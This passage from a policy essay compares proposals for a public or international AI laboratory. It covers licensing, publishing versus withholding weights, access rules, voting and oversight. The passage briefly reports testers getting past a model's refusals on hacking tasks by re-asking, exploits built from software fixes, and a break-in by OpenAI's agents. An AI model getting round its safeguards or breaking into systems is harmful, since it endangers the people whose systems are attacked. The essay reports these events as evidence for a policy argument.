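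That same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. His second essay, at the end of November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh reports that the speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days. The gap fits the prisoner's dilemma because Amodei will accept a much longer delay if his competitors have to accept it too.

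Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. But some members of Congress have similar ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals to create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

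Britain has proposed the most international version. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for it: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham has offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute but has not proposed that governments build models together.

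### What a joint laboratory would add

All these proposals leave the companies in place and try to bind them by common rules. If the rules covered every serious competitor, they would solve the problem that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly to solve, because careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. An American law could cover American companies but not Chinese ones, and the Manchester Compact is so far only a plan.

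A monopoly would have one advantage over licensing, in that inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone outside the laboratory was training above the cap. A licensing authority has to decide whether each new model is dangerous, which is much harder, while the company waits to sell it. MAGIC would have to make the same judgement about its own models, but without competitors or customers pressing for an answer.

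A joint laboratory would also give countries a reason to accept limits. Hausenloy and colleagues saw membership as a core incentive, because states with no leading AI company would gain influence over the technology and a share of its benefits. As Burnham describes it, the Manchester Compact would give those states safer products and expert advice, but no models of their own.

The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would also be more useful if independent scientists could use them to study the new model. The evaluators he wants inside companies could do part of this work, but a public laboratory could give them computers, colleagues and a career that didn't depend on the company they were checking. The laboratory would need the legal right to examine the companies' models, but it would not need to train a larger one.

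Only one of these advantages, simpler inspection, requires a monopoly. Governments could offer members a share in a joint laboratory, and give independent scientists a place to work, while companies continued to train frontier models under licence. If governments can agree on rules and enforce them, the extra safety from closing the private laboratories is therefore probably too small to justify the concentration of power. The case for MAGIC is much stronger if regulators cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

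## Publishing models or keeping them secret

Governments have to decide how much of a public laboratory's work to publish, whether or not they close the private laboratories. LAION's proposal would let anyone download the public laboratory's models. Under the MAGIC proposal, a scientist could go to prison for describing a model to a friend. Many intermediate policies are possible, because a laboratory can publish some parts of its work and withhold others.

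### Five things to open or close

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights gives others the model itself. Training data is more useful for examining the model, for example to check whether the answers to a test were already in the data. Training code and research findings mainly help other developers, since a more efficient training method is far more useful to someone with 100,000 chips than to someone with a laptop. The laboratory can also publish its decisions, explaining why the board released a model and what the safety tests had found. Far more voters could understand that explanation than could understand the code.

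*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a model open when they have released only its weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. A Swiss public consortium has gone further and released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

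The table compares LAION's petition on openPetition and the MAGIC paper by Hausenloy and colleagues with two CAIRNE texts (the 2023 moonshot plan by CLAIRE and euRobotics, and the 2026 article by Hoos and Irgens).

| | LAION | CAIRNE | MAGIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Public | No mention | Kept on isolated machines |
| Training data | Open to researchers | The hub would hold curated data, some of it sensitive; no mention of outside access | No mention |
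| Code | "Open source", without details | No mention | No mention |
| Research findings | Safety results public | No mention | Vetted before any sharing, even with researchers in member states |
| Decisions | Elected institutions oversee the facility; no mention of publication | Two delegates from each state; no mention of publication | Member states act under a treaty; no mention of publication |

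All three plans involve governments in running or overseeing the laboratory, but none includes a promise to publish the laboratory's decisions. CAIRNE's column has the most gaps. Hoos filled one in January 2024, when he told Science|Business that he would make any EU model open source so that others could build new applications on it. He thought a public model would be safer than the companies' models because its developers would not be rushing to satisfy investors, and he called the companies' restraints "band aids". But users can remove such restraints from any model they can download, so a European open model would be safer only if its safety did not depend on them.

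Publishing the training data has its own drawbacks. Even a laboratory that publishes everything else has to keep hospital records confidential. LAION's dataset LAION-5B consists of links to pictures on the web, and The Decoder reported complaints from critics that some links led to copyrighted or private material.

### More people to find the faults

LAION argues that open models are safer because more people can examine them. API users see only a model's answers, while access to the weights and training data would let them look for the cause of a bad answer. LAION expects this access to help academics and enthusiasts find dangers sooner and deal with them openly.

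There is good support for the first half of this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests closed models as well as open ones, but some of its own safety research needs access to the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

LAION's own dataset is a harder test of the argument. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Its researchers could search for them because LAION had published the dataset, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have searched the data used to train CLIP. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people had been downloading the original for well over a year before the withdrawal, and LAION could not recall those copies.

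Finding a fault in a published model is easier than removing it. When programmers repair ordinary software, most users install the new version because they want the fault gone, but someone who wants a model's help in making a nerve agent will keep the faulty version. The Centre for Future Generations warns that applying general open-source arguments to advanced AI without adjustment could undermine the special rules it needs.

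Schuhmann was more hopeful. In his interview with Smith, he recalled the alarm about computer viruses in the 1990s and said they had not overwhelmed the internet because most users want it to be safe. He also asked how to weigh an AI that could cure cancer within five years against a 0.001 percent chance that it would cause a disaster. Those numbers clearly favor the AI, because even if the disaster killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives, while cancer kills about 10 million people a year. But nobody knows how to measure such a probability, and at 0.1 percent the expected loss would be 8 million lives. A laboratory could also use the model to find the cure, then publish the cure and keep the model secret, which is roughly what MAGIC's designers intend.

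### LAION's secured laboratories

LAION wanted to restrict some of its research to safety laboratories with defined security levels like those in biology. Biology's four levels range from handling harmless bacteria on an open bench to wearing sealed suits to work on viruses such as Ebola. LAION asked for such levels only in the safety laboratories, although The Decoder described them as a requirement for the whole institution. In these laboratories, internationally known experts would study high-risk developments under rules set by democratic institutions and design timely countermeasures. They would then make their results available to everyone.

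The countermeasures would apply to developments that would predictably do significant harm "according to broad scientific consensus". AI researchers seldom have such a consensus. Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, so the experts might agree only after the harm had occurred.

Another weakness of the comparison with biology is that biologists usually know which organism they are about to handle, while a model can acquire an unexpected ability during training. To be safe, LAION's staff would have to train every large model at a high security level and move it to a lower one after testing. That would be closer to MAGIC's practice than to the rest of LAION's plan. LAION also did not explain whether a model could ever leave a secured laboratory.

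Tarkowski of Open Future thought that involving elected institutions could make open-source AI responsible. Those institutions could decide what the laboratory released, but they would have little control over how people used a model afterwards.

### MAGIC's rules against leaks

Hausenloy and colleagues also take examples from biology, including the Wuhan laboratory that operates at the highest biosafety level, where they say groups of researchers work independently of one another.

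MAGIC's rules address different kinds of leak. Its machines would have no internet connection, so a thief in another country could not reach them. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so a disloyal one could take only part of the research. Background checks and monitoring are supposed to identify disloyal scientists early. Hausenloy and colleagues point to nuclear facilities, where they say inspectors look at scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Biometric locks, cameras and patrols would protect the building. Non-disclosure agreements would forbid scientists to share what they remember, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left.

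Compartments protect methods better than they protect weights. Knowledge of a method is spread across many people's notes and memories, but a model's weights can be stored in a single file, and the people who run the finished model need all of it. MacAskill's plan to encrypt and divide the weights would help protect them, if the technology works.

MAGIC would even vet its safety findings, because some of them could make other people's models more powerful. Security fixes in ordinary software carry a similar risk. Firefox's programmers publish fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see where the hole was. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,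 a list of the research group's findings.

This supports delaying publication more than keeping findings secret permanently. The attackers would lose most of their advantage if users received each fix on the day its code became public. Hausenloy and colleagues set no deadline for MAGIC to publish a finding, and they do not say who the reviewers would be. A nervous reviewer could hold back a useful safety method indefinitely, and nobody could apply it to the open-weight models already released.

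### Weights that nobody can recall

The company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI warns that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is often weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

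Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Standard tests often missed the change. This complicates LAION's plan, because a town council that fine-tuned a model on its planning files might make it less safe without noticing. Licences are of limited help. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

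A laboratory that keeps its model weights secret can still publish them later, so there is a good case for waiting when the danger is unknown. Waiting achieves less the sooner somebody else publishes an equally capable model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies with closed models may have had equally good ones before releasing them, so the true gap could be larger.

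AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in two ways. On 70 separate tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that AISI built, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded bank would be harder to break into. The table's later estimate of hacking ability comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and its estimate of general ability for the first months of 2026 comes from Epoch AI.

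| Measurement | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (best American model: 6) |

The estimates use different tests, so they don't show a trend. But by every estimate, a closed model's abilities have become available to everyone within about six months.

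Some people conclude that restricting models is pointless. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, sided with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. By Lawfare's account, the alliance no longer believes that governments can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. AISI instead treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Six months is enough to repair a lot of software, though not to replace a hospital's old computers.

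Because the gap is short, keeping MAGIC's models secret would achieve little while other developers go on publishing. Its designers could reply that this is why they want a worldwide ban, but then secrecy is useful only to the extent that the ban works. The short gap also weakens LAION's proposal, since free weights alone would add little to what people can already download. A public laboratory would add more by publishing its data and code, as the Swiss consortium did.

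Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that few organisations have the resources to run, adapt and oversee large models, so open models need support from public institutions. Cost is less of an obstacle to an attacker, who needs the model only for a short time. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

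### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would neither publish nor sell to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Fortune (2026), roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to check their own systems and open-source code.

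By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The same month, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic had an interest in describing its product as alarmingly powerful, but AISI also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. He expected similar abilities to spread before long.

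If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind, one with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would have appeared between early October and early November. AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat such a large jump. In general ability, at least, open models have caught up with Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher.

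Project Glasswing is good evidence that a developer can use a dangerous ability for protection while withholding the weights. It is weaker evidence for MAGIC's rules, because about 50 outside organisations could hardly have used a model kept inside an isolated building. Nobody can tell how many attacks the restriction prevented, and the flaws that partners find remain dangerous until somebody fixes them.

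Anthropic also chose who got help first, and most of the partners it named were large American companies. Their repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, but a hospital with its own unusual software had to wait for help. A public laboratory in the same position would need published rules for choosing its partners.

Organisations outside such a programme may have to rely on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing models with dangerous abilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics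 in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face also has many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage. But a rule that kept all capable models closed would have deprived even Hugging Face of that defence.

### Who could check a secret public laboratory

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a public laboratory than for a company, because taxpayers cannot stop paying for the laboratory the way dissatisfied customers can leave a company. If MAGIC announced that it had proved a model safe, outside scientists could not repeat the proof, and members of parliament would have to take the word of the people who built the model. A MAGIC scientist who doubted the proof could face prison for explaining why in public, because the rules against leaking dangerous methods would also forbid disclosing a failed safety test.

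Publishing the weights does not solve this problem by itself. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models but published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. Outsiders could download the models without learning how Meta had decided they were safe to release. Citizens could better judge whether a laboratory was doing its job if it kept the weights secret but made its decisions public.

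AISI already works somewhat like this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on leading models, many of which outsiders cannot download. In its study of hacking, AISI published the number of steps in the simulated attack, the number of runs and the average result. These details let critics dispute the method while giving criminals almost nothing useful. Readers still have to trust that AISI ran the tests properly, which is easier because AISI did not build the models. MAGIC would need a separate testing body like AISI, with its own access to the weights.

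MAGIC could also have two teams check each other's results without telling anyone outside. Similarly, two large teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with separate detectors. MAGIC's compartments would help, since teams that had not shared their work would be less likely to make the same mistake. But two teams with the same employer might both hesitate to report that an expensive model had failed.

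A scientist who thinks the management is hiding a danger needs someone outside the organization to report it to. The founding treaty could exempt reports to a named inspector from the non-disclosure agreements and protect the scientist from prosecution and dismissal. The inspector would need security clearance, access to the models and the right to report concerns to every member government. Governments could then investigate a failed safety test without publishing the model's weights or the method used to produce them.

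Since a worldwide ban would leave few experts outside MAGIC, the non-compete clause would have to let former staff become inspectors.

Brundage wants a CERN for AI to develop some of the most advanced AI, and to operate transparently and for civilian purposes. The laboratory could do this and still keep dangerous weights secret, provided it publishes its rules, its safety results and the reasons for its decisions. Governments would find it easiest to promise such publication in the founding treaty, because there would be no failures to hide yet.

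## Who may join, use the machines and vote

"Access" to a public AI laboratory can mean four rights: a state's right to become a member, a researcher's right to use the machines, anyone's right to use the results, and a vote on what the laboratory builds. A person or state can have one of these rights without the others. According to EuroHPC JU, which manages the EU's public supercomputers, a Tunisian university may apply for time on some of the older machines. But Tunisia was not among EuroHPC's 35 member states when Bas and Acelas listed them in 2024, so it had no say in how the machines were run. Conversely, under the MAGIC proposal, a state could be a member without any of its scientists ever entering the laboratory.

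### Four rights in four plans

| | States that may join | Who may use the machines | Who may use the results | Who decides what to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION | Five named partners and "other willing countries" | Researchers and institutions worldwide | Anyone | Experts, overseen by elected institutions |
| CAIRNE | EU states and "like-minded countries" | Visiting scientists | The public "owns" them; no details | Two delegates from each state |
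| MAGIC | All | A few vetted scientists | Member states, after safety checks | No voting rule |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States and its allies | The partnership and its companies | Approved users in member states | The US government, after consulting the others |

LAION wants its facility to be widely used but is vague about membership. In the version of *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* on LAION's own site, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) include town administrations and social organisations among those who should no longer depend on companies. They don't say whether a researcher from a country that paid nothing would have to wait behind one from a country that paid. This hardly matters for the finished models, which people can copy without limit, but it matters a great deal for the machines. LAION wanted to provide its computer "like roads",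 but an extra car barely slows other drivers until the road is full, and a popular supercomputer is nearly always full.

The founders of CAIRNE, a network then called CLAIRE, planned for visitors at every level from master's students to senior professors, most of them from the network's own laboratories. They wanted to award much of the research money on scientists' records rather than long applications, with a separate fund for talented beginners. Funding by record saves paperwork but favours people who already have good laboratories. The founders also expected industry to contribute money, whereas Hoos and Irgens now insist on public money alone. This change affects access because a company that helps pay for a computer will usually want time on it.

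The MAGIC proposal separates membership from use more sharply than the others. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban on large training runs but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. They would choose scientists by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, "as possible", international representation. In some versions, outside researchers could also use a remote "compute bank" while MAGIC monitored what they ran. Membership would be open to all states, but not quite voluntary, because states that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

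Belfield would invite countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He takes as his model the F-35 programme, which has three tiers of partners. The tiers differ in how much countries paid, how much technology they receive, whether their companies may bid for contracts and how early they get the aircraft.

Users in the partner countries could reach the partnership's AI model through a central API, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, subject to inspection. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. A licence would give a partner more independence than the API, which the US government could switch off. But unlike a power station, which needs new fuel, a copied model would keep working without further supplies,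 so the partnership would find it hard to take the model back from a country that broke the rules.

### How Europe shares out its supercomputers

EuroHPC is the nearest working example of states sharing AI computers. It divides time on each machine according to who paid for the machine (EuroHPC JU 2021, slides for users). The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, under the founding regulation on EUR-Lex, so EuroHPC manages between 35 and 50 percent of a machine's capacity, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that paid the rest control the remaining time.

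To use machines bought after 2020, applicants must be based in the EU or in a country associated with Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, two EU funding programmes. More countries are eligible for older machines, including Britain, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia. Computing time is free, but successful applicants must acknowledge the help in their publications, take part in events and write a report. Scientists who apply for open research must also publish their results. The general conditions for AI factories don't require this, so a start-up may be able to keep its model to itself.

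The access route depends on the applicant and the size of the job. The table combines EuroHPC's current rules with slides from EuroHPC JU (2026) and the limits in EXCELLERAT's *Open calls and funding*, a guide for users. A GPU hour is one hour on one accelerator.

| Route | Meant for | Amount | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | Small | First come, first served, after basic checks |
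| Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | Assessed continuously |
| Large Scale | Companies with big AI projects | More than 50,000 GPU hours | An industrial innovation group selects, with two deadlines a month |
| AI for science and collaborative projects | Researchers, public bodies and companies | A fixed amount for 12 months | Expert review lasting one month |
| Extreme Scale | Very large projects with high potential impact | An allocation for 12 months | Expert review lasting six months |

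EuroHPC JU allows at most two working days to assess a Playground application, the smallest type of request. The largest requests take much longer, and the Governing Board, on which the member states sit, makes the final decision. In November 2026 EuroHPC JU published the Board's approval of the projects chosen in the eighth Extreme Scale round.

Fifty thousand GPU hours would run a hundred chips for three weeks, which is plenty for adapting an existing model. LAION's 100,000 chips would use up those hours in half an hour. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 50,000 hours amount to about 7 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

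A few large grants can take up most of the time available on a machine. EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists 93,500 hours on the accelerators of Karolina, a Czech machine, and a request size of 25,000 hours. Three such projects would take 80 percent of the time on offer. EuroHPC reserves up to 30 percent of its time for industrial innovation, according to EuroHPC JU slides (2025). That is at most 15 percent of the total on a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time.

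Bas and Acelas concluded in 2024 that no company would get enough time on EuroHPC's machines to train a frontier model, and that giving one company that much time would go against EuroHPC's mission of serving many users. The EU has since made a partial exception. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, its competition for a 400-billion-parameter open model, up to 2.5 percent of its total capacity for a year. Its largest machine, JUPITER, was designed with about 24,000 accelerators, and 2.5 percent of those is 600. At the same speed, 600 accelerators could train the "mixture of experts" version discussed earlier in just under six months. The version that uses all its parameters for every token would take almost five years.

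Apart from such competitions, nobody at EuroHPC votes on what to build. Applicants propose their own projects, experts judge them, and the Board approves the biggest ones. This works well for a shared computer centre, but a laboratory that wants to train one large model has to turn most applicants away, and somebody has to decide that the model matters more than all their projects.

Governments have even less control over the work done at the gigafactories. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, participating states at least match its contribution, and a consortium pays the rest. If the EU and the states each pay 17 percent, together they get 34 percent of the computing time. The EU's share of that time is free for public bodies, EU-funded research and innovation by smaller firms.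 A committee of the Commission and the paying states must approve any change of owner, significant change of purpose, or contract with a foreign user that might threaten security, but the consortium's customers don't need its approval for the models they train.

### Leaving China out

MAGIC's designers and Belfield both want to end the AI race, but only MAGIC would admit both leading competitors, the United States and China.

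Belfield thinks that if China were excluded and could not win, it could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten force, for example through cyberattacks or a blockade. He thinks an alliance would alarm China less than a purely American project, because a president planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would find it hard to secretly persuade several allies and companies to support it. Also, the more the partners visibly spent on one project, the less likely it would be that any of them was hiding another of the same size.

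But Belfield also expects the American government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. Chinese leaders would have little reason to count on allies who could object to an attack but not stop it. The argument also depends on the alliance having a comfortable lead. Raschka measured a three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, which is little time to make a dangerous system safe.

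MAGIC separates membership from research, so China could join, accept the limit on training runs, inspect other countries' data centres and share the benefits without sending scientists into the most secure rooms. It would be unlikely to agree if American scientists could enter those rooms. Two of MAGIC's selection criteria conflict here, because security checks would tend to exclude Chinese scientists but international representation would require including them. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would carry out the checks.

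A safety project can probably leave China out of the laboratory, but not out of the limits on training. If it leaves China out of both, China has a strong reason to keep racing. China's participation matters much less for LAION and CAIRNE, whose plans don't depend on stopping anyone. Chinese companies could download LAION's models like everybody else.

### What poorer states would get

MAGIC's members would first share scientific discoveries and, much later, profits from general-purpose systems that do a large part of today's paid work. Discoveries are easier to share because giving the information to another country costs little or nothing. But a formula for a cancer drug is of limited use to a country with no factory to make the drug and no money to import it.

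Profits would be harder to share. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no formula, no date and no court where a member could appeal. They cite TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, as a treaty that helped developing countries obtain medicines. It is an unfortunate precedent, because TRIPS required most of those countries to grant patents on medicines, and they had to campaign until 2001 for a clear statement that they could override the patents to protect public health.

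Belfield discusses bargaining more frankly. He accepts the moral case that people who bear the risks of AI should share its benefits, but notes that many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, poorer countries share genetic resources and receive some of the benefits in return. He suggests that poorer countries' data might play a similar role in AI, and that rich countries also have an interest in preventing the misuse of AI elsewhere. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give poorer countries.

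Under MAGIC, a country with no AI industry would have some bargaining power. If it had cheap electricity and no limit on training, it would be an attractive place for an illegal data centre, so its signature would be valuable to the other countries. But it would have to bargain before signing, while they still needed its consent, because a vague promise of equitable benefits would leave it dependent on their goodwill afterwards.

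LAION's proposal offers poorer states less money but a firmer right to use the laboratory's models. Once the laboratory had published a model, a ministry in Nairobi could download it without asking anyone, and no later vote could take it away. The ministry would still need computers to run it. These countries would do best with open weights for models that are safe to publish and a fixed amount of computing time, written into the treaty, for using models that are not.

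### Votes and money

Belfield compares three ways for partners to make decisions. They could require everyone's consent, for which he cites the UN Security Council, though only its five permanent members have a veto. They could give each state one vote, as in the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Or they could give each state some basic votes and add more for financial contributions, as in the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three, because each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted.

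Suppose two rich states each pay 40 percent of a laboratory's costs and eight smaller states each pay 2.5 percent. With one vote per state, the small states could decide everything while paying only 20 percent of the costs, and the rich states would probably leave. If votes were proportional to payments, the two rich states could decide everything whenever they agreed, and the small states could affect a decision only when the rich states disagreed.

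A double majority would avoid both results. If the states supporting a decision had to make up more than half the members and provide more than half the money, they would have to include at least one rich state and four small ones. This would also cause more deadlock, which would be a serious problem for a laboratory that has to buy chips quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer tiers of membership.

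The best rule depends on the decision. Partners can reasonably divide computing time according to what each pays, as they do at EuroHPC, because each can use its share as it likes. But a decision to release a dangerous model could affect all of them. If criminals used the model to attack hospitals, a country that had paid 2.5 percent of the costs could suffer as much as one that had paid 40 percent. Votes on release should therefore give small contributors much more weight than their share of the costs.

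Belfield's partners would have no formal vote, but they could complain or leave, which he calls "voice" and "exit". A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies are vital to making the chips. Belfield imagines the allies building a rival project without the United States, though he doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. A partner that had contributed only money would be in a weaker position, since the machines would be in the United States.

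According to Belfield, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no part in its decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A state joining an AI partnership would therefore be wise to get its rights in writing before sending its best people.

### Democratic control through delegates

LAION asked for oversight by "democratically elected institutions", which most readers would take to mean parliaments, but officials usually run joint projects. Under the draft EuroHPC statutes published by the Council of the European Union (2021), each participating state appoints its own representative to the Governing Board. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, and a minister in that government appoints the official who votes on the board. This gives voters some indirect democratic control, though few choose a party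 based on its supercomputer policy.

The gigafactory law shows how weak the link can be. The European Parliament approved an amended text that defined a gigafactory as a facility with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The vote was 604 to 37, with 18 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*. The law that national ministers adopted in the Council requires only "sufficient capacity" to develop and run very large models. The ministers could drop the number because Parliament gives only an opinion under this procedure. Ministers answer to their own parliaments, but members of the European Parliament, the only EU politicians whom citizens elect directly, could not insist on the number.

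Citizens who think the Board has made a bad decision have several weak remedies. They can look up the decision if it is among the many that EuroHPC publishes. They can ask a member of their national parliament to question the minister, which might eventually change one country's vote. The European Parliament votes each year on whether to approve EuroHPC's accounts, and a refusal would embarrass the management but would not reverse any of the Board's decisions. Citizens can also complain to the European Ombudsman about bad administration, but not simply because they would have chosen a different project.

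Citizens would have less influence over the safety projects. Dutch voters could press their government to object to a decision by Belfield's partnership, but that government would have no vote. American voters could at least act through Congress, which Belfield wants to oversee the project along with the courts. At MAGIC, some delegates would represent governments that their citizens can't vote out, and secrecy would keep citizens of every country from learning about many decisions.

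Weak remedies are tolerable when a mistake is temporary. A EuroHPC grant of computing time to a useless project ends within a year or so, and the next applicant may do better. But if a laboratory publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a new government cannot get them back, so citizens need a say before the decision is made. The founding treaty could require the delegates to announce a planned release 60 days in advance and let any member's parliament demand a public hearing during that time. For research too dangerous to discuss in public, a few members of each parliament would need security clearance and the right to question the scientists.

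## What European governments have set up so far

No European AI laboratory yet has a founding treaty that could include such a rule. But since February 2025, the European Commission and several EU states have started four programmes that use CERN's name or do part of what advocates wanted a CERN for AI to do.

| Programme | What it provides | Size | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI gigafactories | Large data centres that companies build with public support | Seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
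| AI in science (RAISE) | Tools and joint research for scientists | Part of a package of over €1 billion | Pilot institute chosen in November 2026 |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Computing time to train one open model | Up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | The EUROPA consortium won in June 2026 |
| EFAI | A non-profit research laboratory | Over €1 billion, plus 100 million GPU hours a year | Launched on 2 December 2026 |

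### Gigafactories under CERN's name

In February 2025, von der Leyen compared four planned gigafactories to CERN. Each was to have roughly four times as many chips as one of the EU's existing AI factories. The European Commission's main argument, according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*, was that all companies, not just the largest, should have access to computers on this scale. The stated goal of the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, which followed in April 2025, was to make the EU "a leading AI continent".

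By the time the Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026, the planned number of sites had risen from four to seven. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total comes to about €4.3 billion a site, or €43,000 a chip. The fund announced in 2025 would have supplied €5 billion a site, whereas the new call offers about €1.4 billion of public money a site and leaves the rest to companies. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the public money actually committed at only about €1 billion.

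Companies would run the sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's requirement for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and describes the public money as guaranteed demand. Building a data centre is less risky for a company if governments have agreed in advance to use much of it.

The public part could still be large. The seven sites would have at least 700,000 chips in total. The maximum public share, 34 percent of the computing time, would equal the full-time use of about 238,000 chips, more than twice what LAION asked for in 2023. But that would be the equivalent of about 34,000 chips at each site, and many public bodies, researchers and small firms would divide the time among their own projects. LAION wanted one team to use the machines to build models for everybody.

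The Commission's main argument for the gigafactories is that they would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign providers. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". McNeil also cites a June 2026 Commission report that lists the EU's five biggest cloud providers as all American. In it, the Commission warned that foreign governments could access European data and that services might be interrupted.

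European data centres would reduce both dangers, but Stan points out that they would still depend on American chips. If the US government stopped deliveries, the installed chips would keep working, but operators would need new ones after about four years. The gigafactories would also pay European electricity prices, which can be two or three times those in the United States or China, so customers would need a reason other than price to choose them.

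### AI for scientists

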